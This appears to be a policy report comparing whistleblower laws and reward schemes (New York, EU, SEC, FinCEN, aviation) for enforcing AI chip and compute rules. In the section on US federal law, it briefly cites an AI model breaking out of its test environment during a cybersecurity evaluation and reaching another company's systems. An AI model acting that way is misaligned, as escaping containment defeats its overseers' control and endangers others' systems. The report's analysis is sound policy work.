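New York's RAISE Act contains no protection against retaliation. An early version protected both employees and contractors, but legislators removed that provision. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said his office believed the state's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in question, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under the final text from the New York State Senate, an employee can report a critical safety incident only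 through the mechanism for the general public and, as in California, the state does not have to review the public's reports. The Act does preserve everyone's rights under existing law.

The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* sets out Section 740 in full, and the text largely supports Bores. The law protects current employees, former employees and self-employed contractors who report any practice of their employer that they reasonably believe breaks a federal, state or local law or regulation, including export controls. They may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. They can report to almost any public body, including Congress. Section 740 also protects someone who refuses to take part in such a practice, such as a clerk who will not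 sign a false statement about who will use a shipment of chips.

The main drawback is that before writing to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. If the company is smuggling chips, that could give the people responsible time to move the servers. Section 740 waives the requirement in some circumstances, including when the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy or conceal evidence, or already knows about the practice and will not correct it. Compliance staff who had watched executives lift one hold after another would have a good argument that an exception applied to them. But anyone who relies on an exception risks a court later finding their belief unreasonable.

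Under section 740, a worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. Retaliation includes threatening to report the immigration status of the worker or a relative, which is a concern for engineers on work visas. However, the law does not hold employers to California's demanding standard of proof, and a worker whose case had no basis may have to pay the employer's legal fees. Neither section 740 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to have an anonymous internal channel or to send updates to the person who reported the breach.

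### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They did not change Article 87, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

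The Directive works through national laws, so the details of a worker's claim depend on the country. It covers more people than California law does, including contractors, shareholders and board members, and LawAI notes that it extends to the whistleblower's family. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. In limited circumstances, it also protects people who go public, for example when an authority has failed to act on their report.

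This protection depends on whether the reporter's contract comes under EU law, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by a group that connects AI insiders with lawyers. An employee in California who reports a breach of the AI Act does not have this protection.

Anyone with the required professional connection can at least use the EU's reporting channel, wherever they work. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened the channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any official EU language. The Office can ask questions through a secure inbox, and the reporter can answer without giving a name. For example, the Office could ask a technician about their rough estimate of the size of a training run.

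According to Pingen, the Office has committed to acknowledging a report within seven working days, saying within 14 whether it can handle the case, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with anyone else. AIWI is not neutral, because it advised the Office on the channel's policies, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

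In the EU, a report about an undeclared training run would reach an authority that can investigate it. The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can request documents from a developer, evaluate the model and ask the developer to withdraw it. California's Attorney General has no comparable role when a danger involves no breach of the law.

The channel is open only to people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model or of certain AI systems. AIWI takes this to include suppliers. Other people can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which requires a name and contact details and takes complaints only about AI systems. The tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The exclusion does not cover Article 52, which requires providers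 to notify the Commission about very large models, but a complaint about that duty would still concern a model rather than a system. A journalist who discovered an undeclared training run would therefore struggle to find an official form that covers it.

### The gap in US federal law

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, and the federal laws that protect private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. These laws mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety. The article gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned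 the government.

Someone who reports smuggled chips is better protected than that employee, because the conduct is already illegal and general state laws such as California's and New York's apply. Other states' laws are uneven, but most of those that protect whistleblowers cover reports of illegal conduct. AIWI notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme may also protect an insider whose information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. This might apply to an employee of a listed server maker that concealed where a large share of its sales was going. The protection would depend on what the company had told investors, so it would not help an employee of a small private reseller.

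A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would give AI workers their own federal protection. Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays them for work, which would include developers, cloud providers and the firms that maintain the providers' data centres. Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress or their own managers.

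The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. It also protects reports of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. An employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security is also a violation, even if the failure is legal, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

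These definitions fit some breaches of compute rules better than others. Chip smuggling is probably not a security vulnerability, because the bill defines AI systems mainly in terms of software and data. It could well be an AI violation, since chips on their way to a Chinese developer are closely related to the development of AI, but a court would have to decide. The same goes for a cloud provider that served a Chinese-owned company without a licence. An undeclared training run breaks no federal law, so an employee would have to show that it posed a danger. A breach of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53 would not count by itself.

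A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The rules of proof would come from the federal law that protects airline workers. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

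In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the proposal, called the amendment its best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but Grassley's bill, as filed, already covers them. Congress had passed neither version as of 20 August.

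### Federal proposals to override state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also contains whistleblower protections, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) describes as a way to turn the leading state laws against retaliation into a national standard.

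Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part of the draft on audits and transparency as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Senators have been negotiating their own text, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's (2026) September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

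The effect on whistleblowers would depend on the wording. A clause aimed at state AI laws would probably leave general employment laws such as sections 1102.5 and 740 in place, because they do not regulate AI. SB 53's section on covered employees is more vulnerable. The clause could also weaken section 1102.5 indirectly. If Congress suspended a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework, ignoring the framework would no longer be illegal, and section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported it. A new federal protection might make up for this, but only if Congress passed it at the same time and it covered at least the same people.

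### Exit agreements and company channels

Employers can also use contracts to keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity that had already vested. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

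Lawmakers have since addressed part of this complaint. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The federal bill would prevent employers from using contracts to waive its protections, and SEC rules already restrict gagging agreements in finance.

But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and none of the American measures would clearly protect a public warning. SB 53, sections 1102.5 and 740, and the federal bill protect reports to officials and managers but do not mention journalists. A developer might still be able to enforce a promise of silence against a former researcher who spoke to a newspaper.

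SB 53 requires a frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or through a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges. It does not require the developer to publish the policy for its internal reporting channel, so a job applicant or contractor may be unable to find out who reads the reports or whether the company promises not to try to identify the sender.

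Cloud providers that do not train frontier models have no such duties under SB 53. Their EU businesses must have an internal reporting channel if they employ at least 50 people, but the Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, so neither law requires chip companies in the United States to have reporting policies.

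### Three people who might report

The table shows how these laws would treat three people who might report a breach. In each column, the researcher and the technician are assumed to work in the place named at the top.

| Reporter | California | New York | European Union | S. 1792, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher employed by a large developer | Protected for illegal conduct and catastrophic risks | Protected, but must usually tell the employer first | Protected for breaches of the AI Act | Protected |
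| Contractor in a cloud data centre | Generally unprotected if self-employed | Protected if self-employed; doubtful if an outside firm is the employer | Protected for breaches of the AI Act, but not for US export-control breaches as such | Protected if the breach is related to AI |
| Salesperson at a reseller in Malaysia | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Doubtful |

The safety researcher has the most options. If a researcher in San Francisco finds that the company has published a false account of how it followed its safety framework, they can use the anonymous internal channel or write to the Attorney General, and California law protects them either way. They have much less protection if the company has sold a model in the EU without telling the Commission that training passed the threshold. The AI Office would accept the report, but the Directive does not protect someone on a Californian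 contract, and SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among its recipients. The researcher would have to rely on staying anonymous.

A contractor's position depends on who pays them. A technician might, for example, notice sealed Nvidia servers like those that inspectors reportedly found at Megaspeed's data centre. If the technician is self-employed and works directly for the cloud provider, New York's section 740 protects them, but California's section 1102.5 generally does not. If an outside maintenance firm employs them, section 740 is less useful, because it protects reports about a practice "of the employer", and the breach belongs to the cloud provider. Even where a law stops the maintenance firm from dismissing the technician, the cloud provider might ask the firm to send somebody else. S. 1792 would be an improvement because it is not limited to violations by the worker's own employer.

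The salesperson may have the best evidence of the three, for example an email in which a Malaysian buyer names the real customer in China. US export controls apply to the resale, and BIS could investigate it. But California's Labor Code covers only contracts under Californian law, New York's law gives no clear rights to someone employed in Malaysia, and the AI Office does not handle breaches of US export controls. S. 1792 does not mention workers abroad, and US courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The salesperson would therefore have to rely on local law and secrecy. An anonymous tip like the one in Singapore would give the salesperson no legal rights, but the reseller would have to work out who sent it before retaliating, which might be easy if only two or three people had handled the order.

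## How does finance persuade insiders to report?

The US government might have paid the Malaysian salesperson millions of dollars if the evidence had concerned a fraud on American investors instead of smuggled chips. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, takes reports from anyone in the world and gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money it collects. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and by September 2026 the SEC had awarded more than $2.4 billion to about 550 people.

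*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025) describes one of the largest cases. In the years after 2008, the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars from its customers' reserve account for its own trading. If Merrill had failed in that period, its customers could not have got all their money back. Insiders told the SEC, and in 2016 Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. In 2018 the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers a total of $83 million, 20 per cent of the settlement.

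### From tip to award

To qualify for an SEC award, a tip must be in writing. It must also be voluntary, which means it arrives before the SEC or certain other authorities question the person about the same subject. The information must be original, drawn from the person's own knowledge or their own analysis of public material. The tipster need not work for the company. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), about 62 per cent of that year's award recipients were insiders. The rest were outsiders, who can include investors and competitors.

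An insider who wants to report to the SEC anonymously has to hire a lawyer. The lawyer submits the tip, keeps a signed declaration with the client's real name, and passes on any questions from the SEC. The client doesn't have to give the SEC their name until it is ready to pay an award. Since these lawyers usually work for a share of the award, they have little reason to take on a weak case, which saves the SEC some of the work of screening tips. About 20 per cent of the award recipients described in Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* sent their tips anonymously.

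The SEC must also protect the identities of whistleblowers whose names it knows. When it publishes an award, it usually blacks out the name of the case and the percentage it paid, because a former colleague could use those details to identify the whistleblower. As a result, outsiders mostly cannot match awards to cases, which makes the programme harder to study.

SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 had contributed to one already under way. An informant can help staff for years by explaining complicated transactions, naming witnesses and telling them which documents to demand.

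If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. Lawyers in the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower ask the investigators what the claimant contributed and recommend a decision to a panel of SEC staff. The claimant can contest the panel's preliminary decision. Any SEC commissioner then has 30 days to call for a further review, and a claimant who still gets nothing can appeal to a federal court.

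The law entitles eligible claimants to between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, split between them if there are several. The SEC chooses the percentage within that range. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved the staff significant time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the wrongdoer.

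If the maximum award would be $5 million or less and the claimant has done nothing wrong, the SEC presumes that it should pay the full 30 per cent of the money it collects. In fiscal 2024 it did so about 90 per cent of the time. A tip that led the SEC to collect $10 million would normally earn $3 million. In larger cases the SEC pays more for significant information, for help during the investigation and for reports of misconduct abroad, which its staff find hard to detect. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it.

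Directors, senior officers, and compliance and audit staff generally cannot claim an award for what they learn through their work, because investigating misconduct is already part of their job. The most important exception applies 120 days after they report the matter internally. They can claim sooner if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation. Under similar rules for export controls, the Supermicro compliance staff who saw executives trying to lift their holds might have qualified immediately, but colleagues whose warnings had only gone unanswered would have had to wait the 120 days.

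### Gagging agreements and the Digital Realty ruling

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In fiscal 2024 it brought 11 cases under the rule, more than in any earlier year. The largest was against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million over settlements that allegedly impeded hundreds of clients from reporting.

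The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any future whistleblower award. A privately held AI developer or cloud provider would need to avoid the same clause. But the rule protects communication with the SEC, so it might not help an employee whose contract prevented them from writing to BIS.

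By September 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports but only five for retaliation. Most people who lose their jobs for reporting have to sue for themselves, and a 2018 Supreme Court decision limits who can do so under Dodd-Frank.

The case, *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, involved a company that owns data centres. Paul Somers, a vice-president, said that Digital Realty fired him after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC. The court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects only people who report to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower that way. If a company fires an employee after they tell a manager but before they tell the SEC, the employee therefore has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

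Employees of listed companies who report internally can still rely on an older, less generous law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, whereas whistleblowers covered by Dodd-Frank can go straight to court, have at least six years to do so, and can recover twice their lost pay.

Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* points out that the ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before, or instead of, telling a supervisor. The SEC's award rules encourage internal reporting, which can increase an award. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. A cautious employee can satisfy both the ruling and the award rules by reporting to the company and the SEC on the same day. New York's section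 740, by contrast, usually requires the worker to tell the employer first. Congress could avoid this conflict for compute rules by protecting internal and external reports equally, as S. 1792 would.

A whistleblower who tells a journalist first can lose the award. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had tipped off a reporter about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He did not bring the same information to the SEC until its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

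### Tips and awards in recent years

SEC whistleblower awards have partly recovered after a steep fall. The SEC awarded more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, up from about $60 million the year before, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the figures for 2023.

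| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards dominate these totals. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024. Wang found that the SEC had awarded $88 million in 2026 by early August, with $77 million going to three people and less than $500,000 each to 14 others. Wang's title calls the average a historic low, but it was above the 2025 average both then and at the end of the year. The many small awards better indicate what a typical successful whistleblower gets, which is far less than the headlines suggest.

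Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become "more stingy". That is one possible explanation, but awards also depend on how much the SEC collects. In fiscal 2026 it obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026), but it will not collect $235 million of that because a court treated that amount as already paid in another case. If it collected the rest and a whistleblower earned the maximum 30 per cent in every case, awards would total about $258 million. Most cases do not start with a whistleblower, so awards from that year's cases will probably be much smaller.

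The number of tips is even easier to misread, because two people sent about half of them. The SEC's total rose by 8 per cent, from 24,980 in 2024 (the law firm Phillips & Cohen's figure) to about 27,000 in fiscal 2025. Those two people sent over 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, everyone else also sent about 11,000 in 2023, so the programme had seemed to be levelling off before the 2025 rise.

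Few tips lead to an award. In fiscal 2025 there were about 300 tips for each person who received an award, even excluding tips from the two prolific senders. This ratio is rough because awards relate to tips from earlier years. Of the people who claimed an award, the SEC paid 48 and turned down 275, usually because the information was not original or investigators had never used it. It also banned five people that year for repeatedly making frivolous claims.

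Most tips come from within the United States. In fiscal 2025 the largest numbers from abroad came from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. The tips from China are encouraging for anyone who hopes insiders there will report on chips, but some may come from investors complaining about Chinese companies listed in New York. Awards are better evidence, as the SEC (2020) reported that three of the eight award recipients in fiscal 2019 lived abroad or had reported misconduct abroad.

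Both whistleblowers and the SEC can be slow. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards because the whistleblower had taken too long to report, compared with three the year before. Whistleblowers can also wait years for their money. The SEC paid $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, so most of the money must have been for awards from earlier years. Grunewald warns that an insider is unlikely to risk a career for a reward that might take a decade to arrive. Delays in reporting could do more damage for chip violations than for financial ones, because a court can order a company to repay money but BIS cannot recall servers from China.

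### Do insiders tell their company first?

When the SEC was designing the programme, companies feared that rewards would tempt employees to bypass internal channels. The available figures suggest that most successful whistleblowers did not. About 80 per cent of the award recipients in the 2015 report had complained internally or knew that the company was already aware of the problem. About two years later, Freshfields' *SEC's whistleblowing program reports record-breaking tips and awards* reported that 63 per cent of all recipients up to then had been insiders, and that 83 per cent of those insiders had first raised their concerns within the company. In fiscal 2019 the figure was seven out of eight recipients. JD Supra, a legal news site, puts the 2021 share at more than 75 per cent.

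The SEC then stopped publishing the figure. *Going Darker*, a law-review article, calls the fiscal 2022 report the least transparent in the agency's history because it left out the share who first reported internally, the proportion of insiders, and the proportion of tips that led to new investigations. The fiscal 2024 report restored only the last two, so nobody outside the SEC can tell whether employees' behaviour has changed since, as one might expect after *Digital Realty*.

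Even the older figures have a serious weakness, because they cover only people who received awards, a tiny and unusual minority of tipsters. The SEC may pay more to those who first reported to their employer, which gives claimants a reason to mention doing so. The figures also leave out people whose company fixed the problem after an internal report and people who gave up after a manager ignored them. They do show that many companies had a chance to act before the SEC became involved.

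Rewards can also make an internal report more effective. In fiscal 2024, one whistleblower received more than $37 million after persistent internal reports led their employer to investigate and confess to the SEC. Under SEC rules, the whistleblower in such a case counts as the source of what the company discloses. A similar provision for compute rules would let a salesperson warn the compliance department about a suspicious order and still qualify for an award if the company then reported it to BIS.

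### Does the programme reduce fraud?

Before the programme existed, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC only 7 per cent. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed about 13 per cent.

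Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The US government buys a great deal of health care, and the False Claims Act lets individuals sue companies that have cheated the government and keep part of what the court awards. This evidence is only suggestive, because health care differs in many other ways and the study could include only frauds that somebody had uncovered. Reporting was also risky for employees. Of those whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

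Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested the SEC programme more directly in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). The programme covered every listed company at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared newly exposed companies with those that already faced a similar threat because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws modelled on the False Claims Act rewarded people who reported frauds against the state. If rewards deter fraud, Dodd-Frank should have reduced it more at the newly exposed companies. Berger and Lee found that accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at these companies relative to the others.

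That is a substantial effect for a programme that costs taxpayers little, but the estimate holds only if fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at the same time, and the financial crisis may have affected the two groups differently. A reward can also reduce fraud while increasing the amount that regulators discover, so a study that counts discovered cases may understate the benefit.

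*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Andrew Call and colleagues, matched employees' complaints with US enforcement cases. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators started proceedings sooner, companies and executives paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. This may be because whistleblowers provided better evidence, or because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway.

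IAPS says existing research also credits the programme with deterring insider trading and leading companies to strengthen their compliance departments, but calls the effects "understudied". The insider-trading result is particularly hard to interpret because federal prosecutors in New York were running a highly publicised campaign against insider trading when the programme began. A stronger compliance department is only an indirect sign of success, since a company can write new policies and set up a hotline and still break the law just as often.

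Together, the studies make it likely that the SEC programme deters some fraud, but none shows how much of the effect comes from the money rather than from confidentiality or a competent office to report to. They also concern accounting at listed companies, where auditors and investors examine the same figures every quarter, while a reseller in Malaysia faces no such scrutiny.

### The Treasury's programme for money laundering and sanctions

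A second US whistleblower programme, run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), already covers some chip smuggling. FinCEN is the part of the Treasury that collects intelligence on money laundering. Congress set up the programme in 2020 and extended it to breaches of US sanctions in 2022. Like the SEC, FinCEN offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases worth more than $1 million.

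BIS has encouraged people to take reports of export violations to FinCEN, because smugglers often also launder money or deal with sanctioned parties. FinCEN's awards can also cover some "related activities", potentially including breaches of the main export-control statute. But IAPS explains that the Treasury or the Justice Department has to bring a case for a whistleblower to receive an award. If BIS alone imposes a civil fine, the whistleblower gets nothing from FinCEN.

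A finance clerk at a server reseller might notice that a Chinese company is paying for an order through three shell companies. The clerk could report this to FinCEN as possible money laundering. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people in Florida with money laundering as well as export offences over Nvidia chips sent to China. If the clerk's report led the Justice Department to recover $20 million, the clerk could receive between $2 million and $6 million.

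A technician at a cloud provider would have a much weaker claim. If the provider rents capacity above the November 2026 limit to a Chinese-owned customer that pays openly from its own account, there may be no money laundering to report, and most Chinese companies are not under Treasury sanctions. The technician could therefore have no prospect of a FinCEN award even if the provider had seriously breached BIS's rule. The promise of a FinCEN award is least reliable for breaches of the newest compute rule and for transactions that look honest.

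The SEC programme has a similar gap, because it pays whistleblowers only when securities law has been breached. If a server maker misled its shareholders and the SEC wins sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can claim an SEC award and a share of what the Justice Department collects in a related case.

### Banks as informants

The US government relies on banks as well as individuals to report financial crime. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when they know or suspect that a transaction involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. They normally have 30 days after spotting the problem. A teller or monitoring software flags a payment, an investigator at the bank compares it with what the bank knows about the customer, and a compliance officer decides whether to file.

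The law supports this duty in two ways. A bank may not tell the customer about the report, so the customer isn't warned in time to move the money or destroy records. The customer also cannot sue the bank for reporting. Without this protection, the bank's lawyers might advise it to keep quiet whenever the evidence was uncertain. Individual employees benefit too, because the report comes from the institution and is part of their normal work.

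Banks already report some suspected chip smuggling. In 2022 FinCEN and BIS asked them to look for signs of customers evading export controls against Russia, and a year later the agencies extended the request to evasion of export controls worldwide. They gave banks a key term to include in these reports so that BIS could find them. A bank might notice that a newly founded company with no history in electronics has paid a server maker $50 million, or that the money came from an unrelated firm in Hong Kong, but it would not know whether servers delivered to Malaysia were later shipped elsewhere.

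The main drawback is the volume of reports. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, which makes the SEC's two prolific tipsters a small problem by comparison. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a real crime but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer, so it has good reason to file whenever it is in doubt. In 2011, the economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf, because investigators learn less from each report as the number of reports grows.

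The duty to report also fails if the bank's managers would rather not look. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said that the bank had left most of its transactions unmonitored and that employees had joked about how convenient it was for criminals. TD Bank had the compliance staff, the software and the legal duty to report, but it lacked somebody willing to tell the authorities about the bank itself. FinCEN's whistleblower programme pays for that kind of report.

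### What would carry over to cloud providers

The customer checks in the November 2026 rule resemble those banks carry out, and a shell company that hides a Chinese parent looks much the same in a cloud provider's files as in a bank's. The provider can also monitor the account over time. It can see that a customer who claimed to run a small online shop has kept 2,000 chips busy for a month, just as a bank can see that a corner shop deposits $100,000 a day.

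Egan and Heim proposed requiring cloud providers to report suspicious customers, but US law does not do so. A provider that discovers a customer has a forbidden owner can refuse the customer without reporting it, and the customer can then try another provider. As with banks, a reporting duty would need to come with a ban on warning the customer and protection from lawsuits. Cloud contracts often promise confidentiality, so a provider without that protection might be afraid to report anything it could not prove.

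The volume of reports should be easier to manage for compute than for banking. Banks watch millions of customers who make billions of small payments, while relatively few companies rent computing power on the scale that compute rules cover. A reporting duty that applied only above a threshold could produce hundreds or thousands of reports a year instead of millions. The reports would also be more specific, since the provider knows the type of chip, the number of hours and the location.

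A cloud provider's incentives may be worse than a bank's. A bank can usually close one suspicious account with little loss of income, but a provider that has built a data centre around a single large customer might not survive losing that customer, so its managers have a strong reason not to ask who owns it. A report there is more likely to come from an employee than from the compliance department, and the employee will need protection from managers who know how much the company could lose.

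The SEC's methods for protecting and paying that employee would mostly work for AI compute rules too. A lawyer can pass on a tip about servers as easily as one about accounts. BIS could ban gagging agreements, give credit for internal reports and make staff who check customers wait 120 days before claiming an award, but it would need more staff. The SEC's whistleblower office had 18 lawyers in 2024, mainly to assess claims. Grunewald found in June 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

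Awards are harder to transfer because they require a large fine that the regulator can collect. Export-control fines can be large enough, and a US bill would pay awards from them on the SEC's model. But California's maximum fine for most breaches of SB 53 is $1 million, and the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed that amount, so one such breach would not qualify under the same threshold. The EU can impose much larger fines on a developer that hides a training run, but it offers whistleblowers no share of them. Even a large fine may be uncollectable. A foreign reseller might owe BIS $100 million but have only a few thousand dollars in the bank, and 30 per cent of what BIS could collect would hardly cover the whistleblower's legal fees.

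## How does aviation collect reports without paying for them?

US pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and air traffic controllers send the government roughly 10,000 safety reports a month without being paid. They get some protection from punishment if they report an honest mistake, whereas the SEC offers whistleblowers a share of a fine. Reports of deliberate wrongdoing are covered by a separate law against retaliation, which has worked much less well.

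Compute rules call for both approaches because a cloud provider may misidentify a customer's owner by mistake or knowingly hide who the owner is. An employee might readily report the mistake if nobody would be punished for it, but reporting the concealment means accusing a manager.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Everyone on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to other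 airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA researches aviation as well as exploring space, and has no power to punish pilots. *ASRS*, a NASA paper, explains that NASA agreed partly because it wanted data on human error.

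NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, mostly with FAA money. Its analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. A committee from across the industry advises on how the system works. The NASA paper gives this committee much of the credit for persuading pilots and other staff to trust the system, because committee members recommended ASRS to their own unions and associations.

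### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies below the permitted altitude. The pilot describes the event on a form, online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds the pilot's name and contact details.

Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They check whether it describes a crime or an accident, which NASA handles differently, and whether it reveals a hazard that somebody needs to hear about quickly. If there is such a hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can fix the problem. In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport decided to enlarge a painted "X" on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA could not have ordered the change, because the reporting system has no power to correct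 problems.

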